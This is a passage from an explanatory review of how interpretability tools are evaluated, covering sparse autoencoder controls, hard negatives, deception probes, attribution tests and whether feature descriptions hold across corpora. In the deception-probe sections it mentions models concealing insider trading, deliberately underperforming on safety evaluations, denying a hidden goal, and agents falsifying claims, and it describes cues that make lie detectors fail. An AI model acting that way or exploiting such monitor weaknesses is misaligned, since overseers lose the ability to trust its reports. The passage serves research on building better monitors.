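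Sparse probing scores barely change when the decoder's directions are constrained, but sparse probing never uses those directions, and the encoder was free to learn in every row. Autointerpretability doesn't use them either, so the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.87 mainly shows that a trained encoder produces describable features even when the decoder is constrained.

The frozen encoder is the stricter control for autointerpretability and sparse probing. In the BatchTopK version, roughly 30% of its features still had an autointerpretability score above 0.7, so a researcher using that threshold would accept them even though their activation patterns are random projections. In sparse probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, and its advantage over guessing was 62% of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of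 thousands of random directions will line up with almost any concept.

The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 still contained some information about Gemma's activations. Its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so they favoured the directions in which the activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, the score was 0.669, significantly below the trained SAE's 0.721. For each control, Korznikov and colleagues used the way of drawing directions that scored best, which also favours the controls a little, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

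Causal editing scores also need to be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. One JumpReLU control on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 in causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every control scored at least 0.49. In these two layers, even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing, so close scores are weak evidence about the controls. The comparison is informative in only one of the three layers, layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.72.

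The main curves, which cover five levels of sparsity, use one seed each. Korznikov and colleagues ran three seeds only at 160 active features, and they scored autointerpretability in a single run on 200 features per SAE. With three seeds, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. In sparse probing, where the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, the reported spread gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.08 for the trained SAE's advantage. An advantage of 0.08 would be more than a third of the trained SAE's margin over guessing.

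Repeating the evaluation on one trained SAE misses most of the variation across seeds. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the scoring five times on a fixed SAE from layer 12 of Gemma, and the RAVEL score varied by at most 0.3% of its mean. By contrast, the score of the trained BatchTopK SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, or about 7% of its mean.

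The controls show that an SAE can get respectable scores even when one half of it learns little or nothing, so a good score alone doesn't prove that the SAE found the model's features. The evidence that training adds nothing is much weaker, and Korznikov and colleagues don't make that claim. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. For new designs, they recommend training all three controls on the same data and reporting the gap for each score separately.

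### SAEs on randomly initialised networks

A trained SAE can also give a false positive by finding real structure that the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by leaving the SAE intact and randomising the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each:

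- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a copy with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a copy with redrawn weights that kept the trained embeddings;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

The version with noise is a negative control for the scoring method. In this version, a word such as "dog" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so no feature can respond to it consistently, and a sound scoring method should give scores close to chance.

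Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each SAE. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens activate that feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Across model sizes and layers, the randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the version with noise. Heap and colleagues show this mostly in graphs, but their examples from the largest model indicate the scale. Two randomly sampled features from the trained model's first layer scored 0.96 and 0.97, and two from layer 28 scored 0.71 and 0.63. The examples from the version with noise scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

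The features help explain the scores. One from layer 24 of a randomised model responded to the word "tasks" in all three of its top examples, and its description mentioned tasks, responsibilities and jobs. Another responded to "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Andersen". A description of a feature like this can predict its activations well, even though the feature only detects a word.

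Heap and colleagues measured this by using entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average over all features hides this difference, because a feature for a single word scores at least as well as one for an abstract idea.

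A random network might have such features because, as with the probes, the structure is already in the text and survives the random layers. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = D**z**, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. This changes the directions but not the sparse code **z**, so an SAE could still find it. Random networks might also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small artificial models and left open which matters more.

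Some of the similarity may come from the scoring method. In a forum thread about the finding, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter relayed the view of several interpretability researchers that the results are valid but that the automated scoring explains part of them. A robustness check by Heap and colleagues also suggests this. They trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only four active features. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones but received similar autointerpretability scores.

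Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average autointerpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything extra from a trained model. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. Their entropy measure, which they call preliminary, did separate trained models from randomized ones.

Heap and colleagues ran several seeds only on the smallest model, so for most model sizes the experiment shows a resemblance but gives no p-value. The randomisation test used for probes would provide one. It needs at least 19 random copies to reach the 5% level, which at the paper's reported running times would take about 19 hours on one GPU for Pythia-160M and about 1,330 hours for Pythia-6.9B.

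## Hard negatives and matched controls

Randomising a network or an SAE removes what it has learned. This makes a clean control but an unusual one, because people use interpretability tools on trained networks and real text, where the property they are looking for occurs alongside others. Lies often follow an instruction to lie, and careful reasoning often contains the word "wait". A benchmark needs cases that have one without the other to show which of the two a tool responds to.

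### Why random negatives make a tool look good

Suppose someone tests a lie detector on 100 conversations in which a person lies and 100 cooking recipes. Many of the conversations contain the word "lie", and the recipes don't. A detector that only looks for this word would separate the two groups well, as would one that looks for question marks or the absence of cooking terms. Randomly chosen negatives differ from the positives in so many ways that a detector can pass without detecting lies.

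Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a small group of SAE features that clearly separated written-out reasoning that had earned a high reward in training from reasoning that had earned a low one. The features mostly separated finished solutions from unfinished ones, so this result does not show that the SAE had learned what good reasoning looks like. A classifier that used only the words of the text reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5.) Three formatting cues alone, including length and whether the text put its final answer in a box, reached 0.70. Of the high-reward examples, 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the others.

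### Building hard negatives

A benchmark's designer can build hard negatives in four steps:

1. List the cues that go with the property. A classifier trained on the text alone will find many of them, as it did for Nagilla and colleagues. Others turn up in the passages that the tool scores highest, or in the way someone made the dataset.
2. For each cue, write or mine cases that keep the cue and drop the property, and cases that keep the property and drop the cue.
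3. Ask people who have seen neither the tool's output nor the intended labels to label the finished cases, and discard those they disagree on.
4. Keep some types of cue out of development, and test on them only when the tool is final.

For a feature that supposedly detects backtracking, where a writer gives up on one plan and tries another, the second step might give these sentences:

| | Contains "wait" | Doesn't contain "wait" |
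|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "Wait, that road is closed. Let's go back." | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." |
| No backtracking | "Please wait by the entrance." | "The entrance is on the left." |

The sentences on the diagonal from bottom left to top right come from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which removed such cue words from reasoning texts and measured how often SAEs still detected backtracking. An SAE trained on averages over long stretches of text detected 66% of the cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. A benchmark needs the cue-free cases to reveal this difference, and it needs "Please wait by the entrance" to catch a feature that detects backtracking but also responds to the word "wait" on its own.

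Writing the cases by hand gives the most control, but the writer's style can become a new cue. If a language model writes all the hard negatives and the positives come from real transcripts, a tool can pass by recognising the model's prose. Using the same source for all four kinds of case helps, as does training the text-only classifier again on the finished set. The classifier should do little better than guessing, unless the words themselves determine the label.

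Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cross a cue with the property in much of their dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. They take a conversation in which the assistant has answered truthfully or falsely, and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with the reply "Yes" or "No". "No" is a lie after a true answer, and "Yes" is a lie after a false one. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the earlier lie nor the word "yes" alone predicts whether the final reply is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using a separate language model's judgments as the reference. This is a useful check, but language models had also filtered the labels, so the labels and the reference could share some errors.

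Other models can serve as hard negatives for a tool that describes a whole model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes in words how a modified model's activations differ from the original's. Each modified model has a different secret word, so naming another model's word is a false positive. On held-out versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the tool named the right word 35.8% of the time on average. It mentioned most wrong words less than 2% of the time, but it mentioned "snow" up to 12.6% of the time for some models with a different secret word. The tool's training had introduced this bias, which an average over all the words would have hidden.

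### Reasoning features in sparse autoencoders

To find reasoning features, researchers often run an SAE on worked solutions and on ordinary text, then pick the features that are more active on the solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what such features respond to.

Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut the passages to 64 tokens and measured each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04,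 depending on the model, layer and collection. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But general web text is the same kind of control here as the recipes are for the lie detector.

In the first test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or adding short phrases. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect compared with untouched passages.

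Across 14 combinations of model, layer and collection, the insertion raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by a d of at least 0.2, a threshold that includes small effects. The share of features with a large effect, at least 0.8, was between 23% and 66%, and in two older Gemma 2 models it was never above 8%. Keeping the best of eight methods probably added few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2 even in eight attempts.

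The averages can also make the effect look more complete than it was. In the combination where the fewest features responded to insertion, the mean activation rose from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

A second test covered 248 features that had barely responded to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and examples and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning text did. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

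None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This is strong evidence against inferring that a feature represents reasoning from its higher activity on reasoning texts. It is weaker evidence that the SAEs contain no reasoning features, because the test has no positive control, meaning a feature that is known to track its concept and that the procedure correctly passes. A search that could find counterexamples for any feature would also give zero out of 248. The same language model wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, so the labels lack the independent check in step 3. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, and accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

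They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to prefer cues. Suppose an activation on reasoning text is the sum of a cue, which always lies along the same direction, and a varied part that depends on how the writer phrases the reasoning:

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

Here **v**₁ is the cue's direction and **g** is spread at random over *k* − 1 other directions, all perpendicular. If the SAE's features match these directions exactly, the sparsity penalty λ lowers each strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is less than λ/2.

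Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and the varied part has 100 directions. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75. Each of the other directions has a typical strength of 0.1, so few exceed the threshold of 0.25, and the code keeps less than 1.5% of the varied part's squared length. The cue survives because it is concentrated in one direction, even though the varied part was just as large overall. Real features aren't perpendicular and a real SAE has to learn its directions, so this example shows how the preference could arise but doesn't show that it caused these results.

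### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from its activations when it was told to be deceptive. The model stated the same facts in both cases. The probe reached an AUC above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets from that work and from Liars' Bench, a later benchmark for lie detectors. Its AUC ranged from 0.984 to 0.374, which is worse than guessing. It also flagged harmless fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked about software problems in the 737 MAX, the model answered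 truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

A probe trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions may be detecting the instruction to deceive, or the kind of situation that calls for deception, rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) controls for this directly by inserting responses that make no claim about the fact in question, so the model isn't lying under either instruction. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart, so a high AUC on this task doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

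*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of eight earlier linear probes, trained on different data. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and again as a helpful assistant. The dataset includes only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely, and the first author checked the answers by hand.

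On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 when every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's. In that setup, the prompt alone was enough to identify the label. Von Klinski and colleagues then put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

They also built three datasets in which a suspected cue is misleading. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one. In the second, the prompt gives the character a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without asking the character to state it. In the third, the model has to put its answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

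| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
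| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes scored reasonably well with separate prompts but fell below chance with a shared prompt. In the last column, a probe that detected neither truth nor obedience would score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that the first two probes consistently rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one.

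The new probe's training data includes questions where the model is told to answer wrongly, so truth and obedience no longer always coincide. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The test with a shared prompt is more informative, though truth and obedience conflict there too. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored only 0.171 with a shared prompt. Some other cue must have caused the low score, which is a good reason to keep some types of cue out of development.

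The same answer could be a positive in one benchmark and a hard negative in another. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, while Natarajan and colleagues treat harmless role-play as something a deception probe should ignore. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

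Training a model to have a known secret avoids part of this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written-out reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, and a probe still separated them with an AUC of 0.995. No cue in the text could explain this. The two models were trained differently, so the probe might be detecting some other difference between them, but that is less likely because the probe was trained on separate data.

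### Comparing chosen tokens with random ones

Ma and colleagues compared passages containing inserted tokens with untouched ones, so some of the effect could come from inserting any tokens. Inserting the same number of random tokens would have controlled for this. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses such a control to test attribution methods, which score how much each input token mattered to a model's output.

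The test keeps the 20% of tokens that the method ranks highest, removes the others and measures how much of the prediction remains:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no input) / (full score − score with no input)

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no input it is 0.50. Retention, the share of the score above the no-input baseline that the two words preserve, is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They compare this with the retention of 50 random pairs of tokens. If the chosen pair beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

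The random sets control for the effect of removing words. A sentence with most of its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, and this alone can change the output. If removing words lowers every score by about the same amount, the chosen pair and the random pairs stay in the same order, and the win rate reflects only which tokens remain.

The damage may not be equal, though. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with a second intervention that replaces words with text from other examples instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention-based attribution fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was about 77% with both interventions. The random sets evidently don't control for every effect of an intervention, so a result is more convincing when two interventions agree.

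Basu and Chakraborty also report that attribution did worse than random in 18 of their 56 tests with deletion. This counts every win rate below 50%, including some above 49%. Only two were below 40%, the level at which their chart marks an explanation as misleading.

The random tokens in this test match the chosen ones only in number. A method that always picked long, rare words would probably beat random sets full of "a" and "the", even if it used no information about the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the token vectors of Pythia-160M for word categories, using control tokens that are of the same type as the real ones, such as lowercase words or punctuation, and have about the same frequency, length and vector size. Attribution tests could match their random tokens in the same way.

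### From error rates to false alarms

Hard negatives can make up a small share of the text a tool sees and still cause most of its false alarms. In an invented example, one passage in 1,000 contains a lie, and a probe catches 95% of the lies. It wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text and 20% of hard negatives, such as fiction about liars, which make up 5% of the passages without a lie. In a million passages, this gives:

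| | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1,000 | 950 |
| Ordinary text | 949,050 | about 9,490 |
| Hard negatives | 49,950 | 9,990 |

Precision, the share of flagged passages that contain a lie, is 950 out of about 20,430, or 4.6%. Slightly more than half of the false alarms come from the hard negatives. If the benchmark had contained only ordinary text, the 1% false-alarm rate would have applied to all 999,000 negatives, and estimated precision would have been 8.7%.

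In general, if π is the share of positives, *r* the share of them that the tool catches, and each type of negative *s* has a share *w*ₛ and a false positive rate *f*ₛ, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π) Σ *w*ₛ*f*ₛ)

A 95% detection rate is also optimistic at such a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on transcripts of AI agents and reports an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsified claims. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts containing such claims, and with one that flags 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

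Hard negatives are chosen to be difficult, so a single score computed on a set that is half hard negatives exaggerates the errors people will meet in practice. In the example, such a set would give a false positive rate of 10.5%, when the rate in use is just under 2%. A benchmark can avoid this by reporting the false positive rate for each type of negative separately and weighting it by how often that type is likely to occur. If hard negatives make up 0.5% of the negatives, precision is 8.0%, and if they make up 20%, it is 1.9%. A customer-service company and a fiction-writing site could use the same benchmark with different weights.

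The weights have to come from the text the tool will be used on. Hard negatives are often common enough to count in a random sample, and in the example 1,000 random passages would contain about 50 of them. It also helps to decide first which kinds of deception matter, as Natarajan and colleagues advise, because this determines whether role-play is treated as a lie or as a hard negative.

Counterexamples found by searching, like those in Ma and colleagues' second test, can't go into this calculation. The search kept only texts on which the feature failed, so the error rate on them is always 100%. Such counterexamples can refute the claim that a feature responds only to reasoning, but estimating how often the feature errs requires hard negatives collected without looking at its activations.

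## Feature explanations scored on text from other corpora

People usually describe a feature after reading passages from a single corpus. A held-out corpus shows whether the description also fits text from elsewhere.

### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT's last layer. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron.

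In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had read only the Quora questions would have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

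To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
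| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, so it is a negative control for the idea that single neurons have special meanings. The neurons did no better than this control, and they averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four sources also occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The same direction therefore leads to a different group of similar sentences in each source. The annotators also contributed, since some were much more likely than others to see a pattern.

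BERT had some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, against 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but over 90% of the relationships found in one source did not hold in at least one other. Some of these failures may be due to noise in the word counts.

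### Measuring whether a feature keeps its score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper from July 2026, carried out a similar test on SAE features. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Gemini Flash described the features and then scored the descriptions in four ways:

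- For simulation, it predicts from the description how strongly the feature is active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so guessing gives 0.
- For detection, it judges which passages activate the feature. The score is the AUC.
- For fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. The score is again an AUC.
- For purity, it rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. The score is high if the passages that express it are also the ones that activate the feature most.

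Each experiment varied one part of this procedure. One varied the corpus, using 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code, for 40,000 passages in total. The others varied the random draw of passages, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of a description.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well features keep their scores through such a change:

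ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's scores around its average. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score under every condition, while an ICC of 0 means that a feature's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor.

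In this invented example, three features have one set of scores on the first corpus and two possible sets on the second:

| Feature | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2, stable | Corpus 2, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ICC with corpus 1 | | 0.88 | 0.00 |

In the stable case, the simplest estimate gives a variance of 0.0375 between features and 0.005 within them, so the ICC is 0.0375/0.0425, or 0.88. In the reshuffled case, the features' averages differ no more than the variation within features would produce alone, so the estimated variance between features is zero, and so is the ICC. If the averages differed even less, the estimated ICC could fall slightly below zero. The average score on corpus 2 is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

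The other measure is the overlap between lists of the top *k* features, called the Jaccard index:

J = features in both lists / features in either list

Two top-ten lists that share two features have a Jaccard index of 2/18, or 0.11. Two lists of *k* features drawn at random from *N* would have an index of about *k*/(2*N* − *k*). On Pythia, 190 features were active in all four corpora, so the chance value is 10/370, or 0.027. The lift is the observed index divided by the chance value, here about 4.1. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

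### Stable averages and unstable features

The table gives the ICC for each kind of change, with Pythia's value before the slash and Apertus's after it.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
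| Model writing the description | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording of the description | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores depended far more on the passages than on the wording of the explanations. On Pythia, the ICC for simulation was 0.860 across paraphrases but 0.028 across corpora, and the ICC for detection was 0.824 across paraphrases but 0.151 across corpora. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made wording look less important than it is. However, paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar ICCs of 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection.

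Most of this did not show in the average scores. Mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, and mean simulation between 0.567 and 0.705. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with those on another no more than chance would predict, with an average lift of 0.68. The overlap was higher for detection, with a lift of 4.34. This overlap matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for closer study or for steering a model.

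Detection scores are also coarse. With ten passages that activate the feature, ten that don't, and yes-or-no answers, the AUC moves in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and the rule for breaking ties can affect which features rank in the top ten.

The averages were much less stable across random draws of passages, even though all the passages came from the Pile. Mean simulation on Pythia ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 over five draws. Chance can't easily explain this range, because averaging over 239 features should have evened out random variation. The five draws gave similar averages on Apertus, in the same order. Each draw may have taken passages from the same positions in every feature's list, which could have shifted all the scores together. A shared shift lowers the ICC, although it leaves the ranking of features unchanged. It doesn't affect the overlap of the top ten, but for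 simulation this overlap was also near chance, with a lift of 0.82.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the scoring procedure matter more than the SAE's architecture. They divided the variance among the corpus, the draw, the describing model, the wording and the architecture. In their results table, architecture accounts for at most 2% of the variance on Pythia and 15% on Apertus. The percentages in their text differ somewhat but support the same conclusion.

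This comparison probably understates the effect of architecture. The effect of a corpus change can also be measured on individual features, but two SAEs have different features, so only their overall score distributions can be compared. On averages alone, architecture mattered about as much as the corpus. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.602 to 0.756 across three architectures, a slightly wider range than across the four corpora. The results are a good reason not to compare scores from papers that used different corpora or draws. They are weaker evidence against comparing the average scores of two SAEs tested with the same procedure, ideally repeated over several corpora and draws.

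### Narrow features or noisy scores

A low ICC across corpora may reflect differences between the texts rather than unreliable scores. For example, a feature that detects legal citations may well score differently on court rulings and on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but reply that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4. They argue that specialised features can't explain that result, because both corpora contain general web text.

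As evidence for this pair, they cite a lift of 0.68 for the top ten features on both models. A single pair of corpora can't produce that number, because two lists that share no features have a lift of 0, and two that share one have a lift of at least 1.2, even with the smallest pool of features in the experiment. The value matches their Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, including those with Wikipedia and code. The corresponding average for Apertus is 0.97. They give no separate ICC for the Pile and C4.

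The two corpora also differ in content, though both are labelled "general web text". The Pile combines many smaller datasets, including scientific papers and code. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings probably avoid the BERT illusion because the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of these datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations were confined to one kind of text.

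The random draws are better evidence of noise, because they all came from the Pile. For simulation and purity, the ICC was as low across these draws as across corpora. One Pythia feature received five nearly identical descriptions, all about algebraic equations, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Different passages can therefore change a simulation score greatly even when the description stays the same. The comparison with the corpus experiment isn't exact, because that experiment used each feature's top ten passages, while each random draw took ten from the top 100.

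Another difficulty with the corpus experiment is that Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new description for each corpus, so both the description and the passages changed. One feature's description on the Pile mentioned products, services or technical processes and scored 0.813 in simulation. On Wikipedia, the description became "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" and scored 0.444. This shows that the whole procedure gives different results on different corpora, but it doesn't show whether the description from the Pile would have predicted the feature's activity on Wikipedia.

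A benchmark can separate noise in the score from a real difference between corpora by keeping the feature description fixed. The designer writes the description from one corpus, then scores it on two fresh samples of that corpus and on a different corpus. If the scores on the two samples differ as much as the scores on the two corpora, the score is too noisy to show a difference between domains. If the samples agree but the score falls on the other corpus, the description doesn't carry over to that corpus.

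The next step is to look at the errors. If a feature described as detecting legal citations is inactive on novels that contain none, the description may still be correct. If it is inactive on the legal citations in a new corpus, the description is too broad. If it activates there on something unrelated, as neuron 221 did, the description is incomplete or wrong.

The benchmark should also report how many features it could score on each corpus. On Pythia, 258 features were active at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia. Scoring only the features that are active on every corpus makes the corpora comparable, but it removes the most specialised features.

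### Four ways to hold out text

"Held out" can refer to several kinds of separation between the data used to build a tool and the data used to test it, and each prevents a different kind of leak.

| What is held out | What it prevents | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Testing on the same passages used to fit the tool | Near-copies of those passages |
| Whole groups of near-copies | Success through remembered wording | Formatting and topics typical of the source |
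| A whole corpus | Success through the quirks of one source | Cues common to every version of the task in use |
| A whole concept or task | Success through cues specific to one concept or task | Cues that the new task happens to share |

A benchmark should at least split passages at random between writing a feature's description and testing it, and even this is easy to get wrong. If it uses the same ten passages for both, a model can score well by listing what they mention.

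Deduplication matters because near-copies are common. The Quora dataset consists of pairs of questions, many of them the same question in different words, so a random split could put one in the fitting data and the other in the test data. Question-answering datasets have the same problem because they often include several questions about one passage. Grouping related items before splitting keeps each group entirely on one side.

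Held-out text from the same source shares any quirk that runs through the whole source. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a quirk in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Testing the feature on text from another source would show whether its score depends on this difference.

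A corpus with a different name can still contain the same kind of text as the training data. Van der Ben and colleagues' SAEs were trained on the Pile, which includes Wikipedia articles and code from GitHub. Their separate Wikipedia and GitHub corpora were therefore not a new kind of text for the SAEs, though they may have been new to the model that wrote the descriptions.

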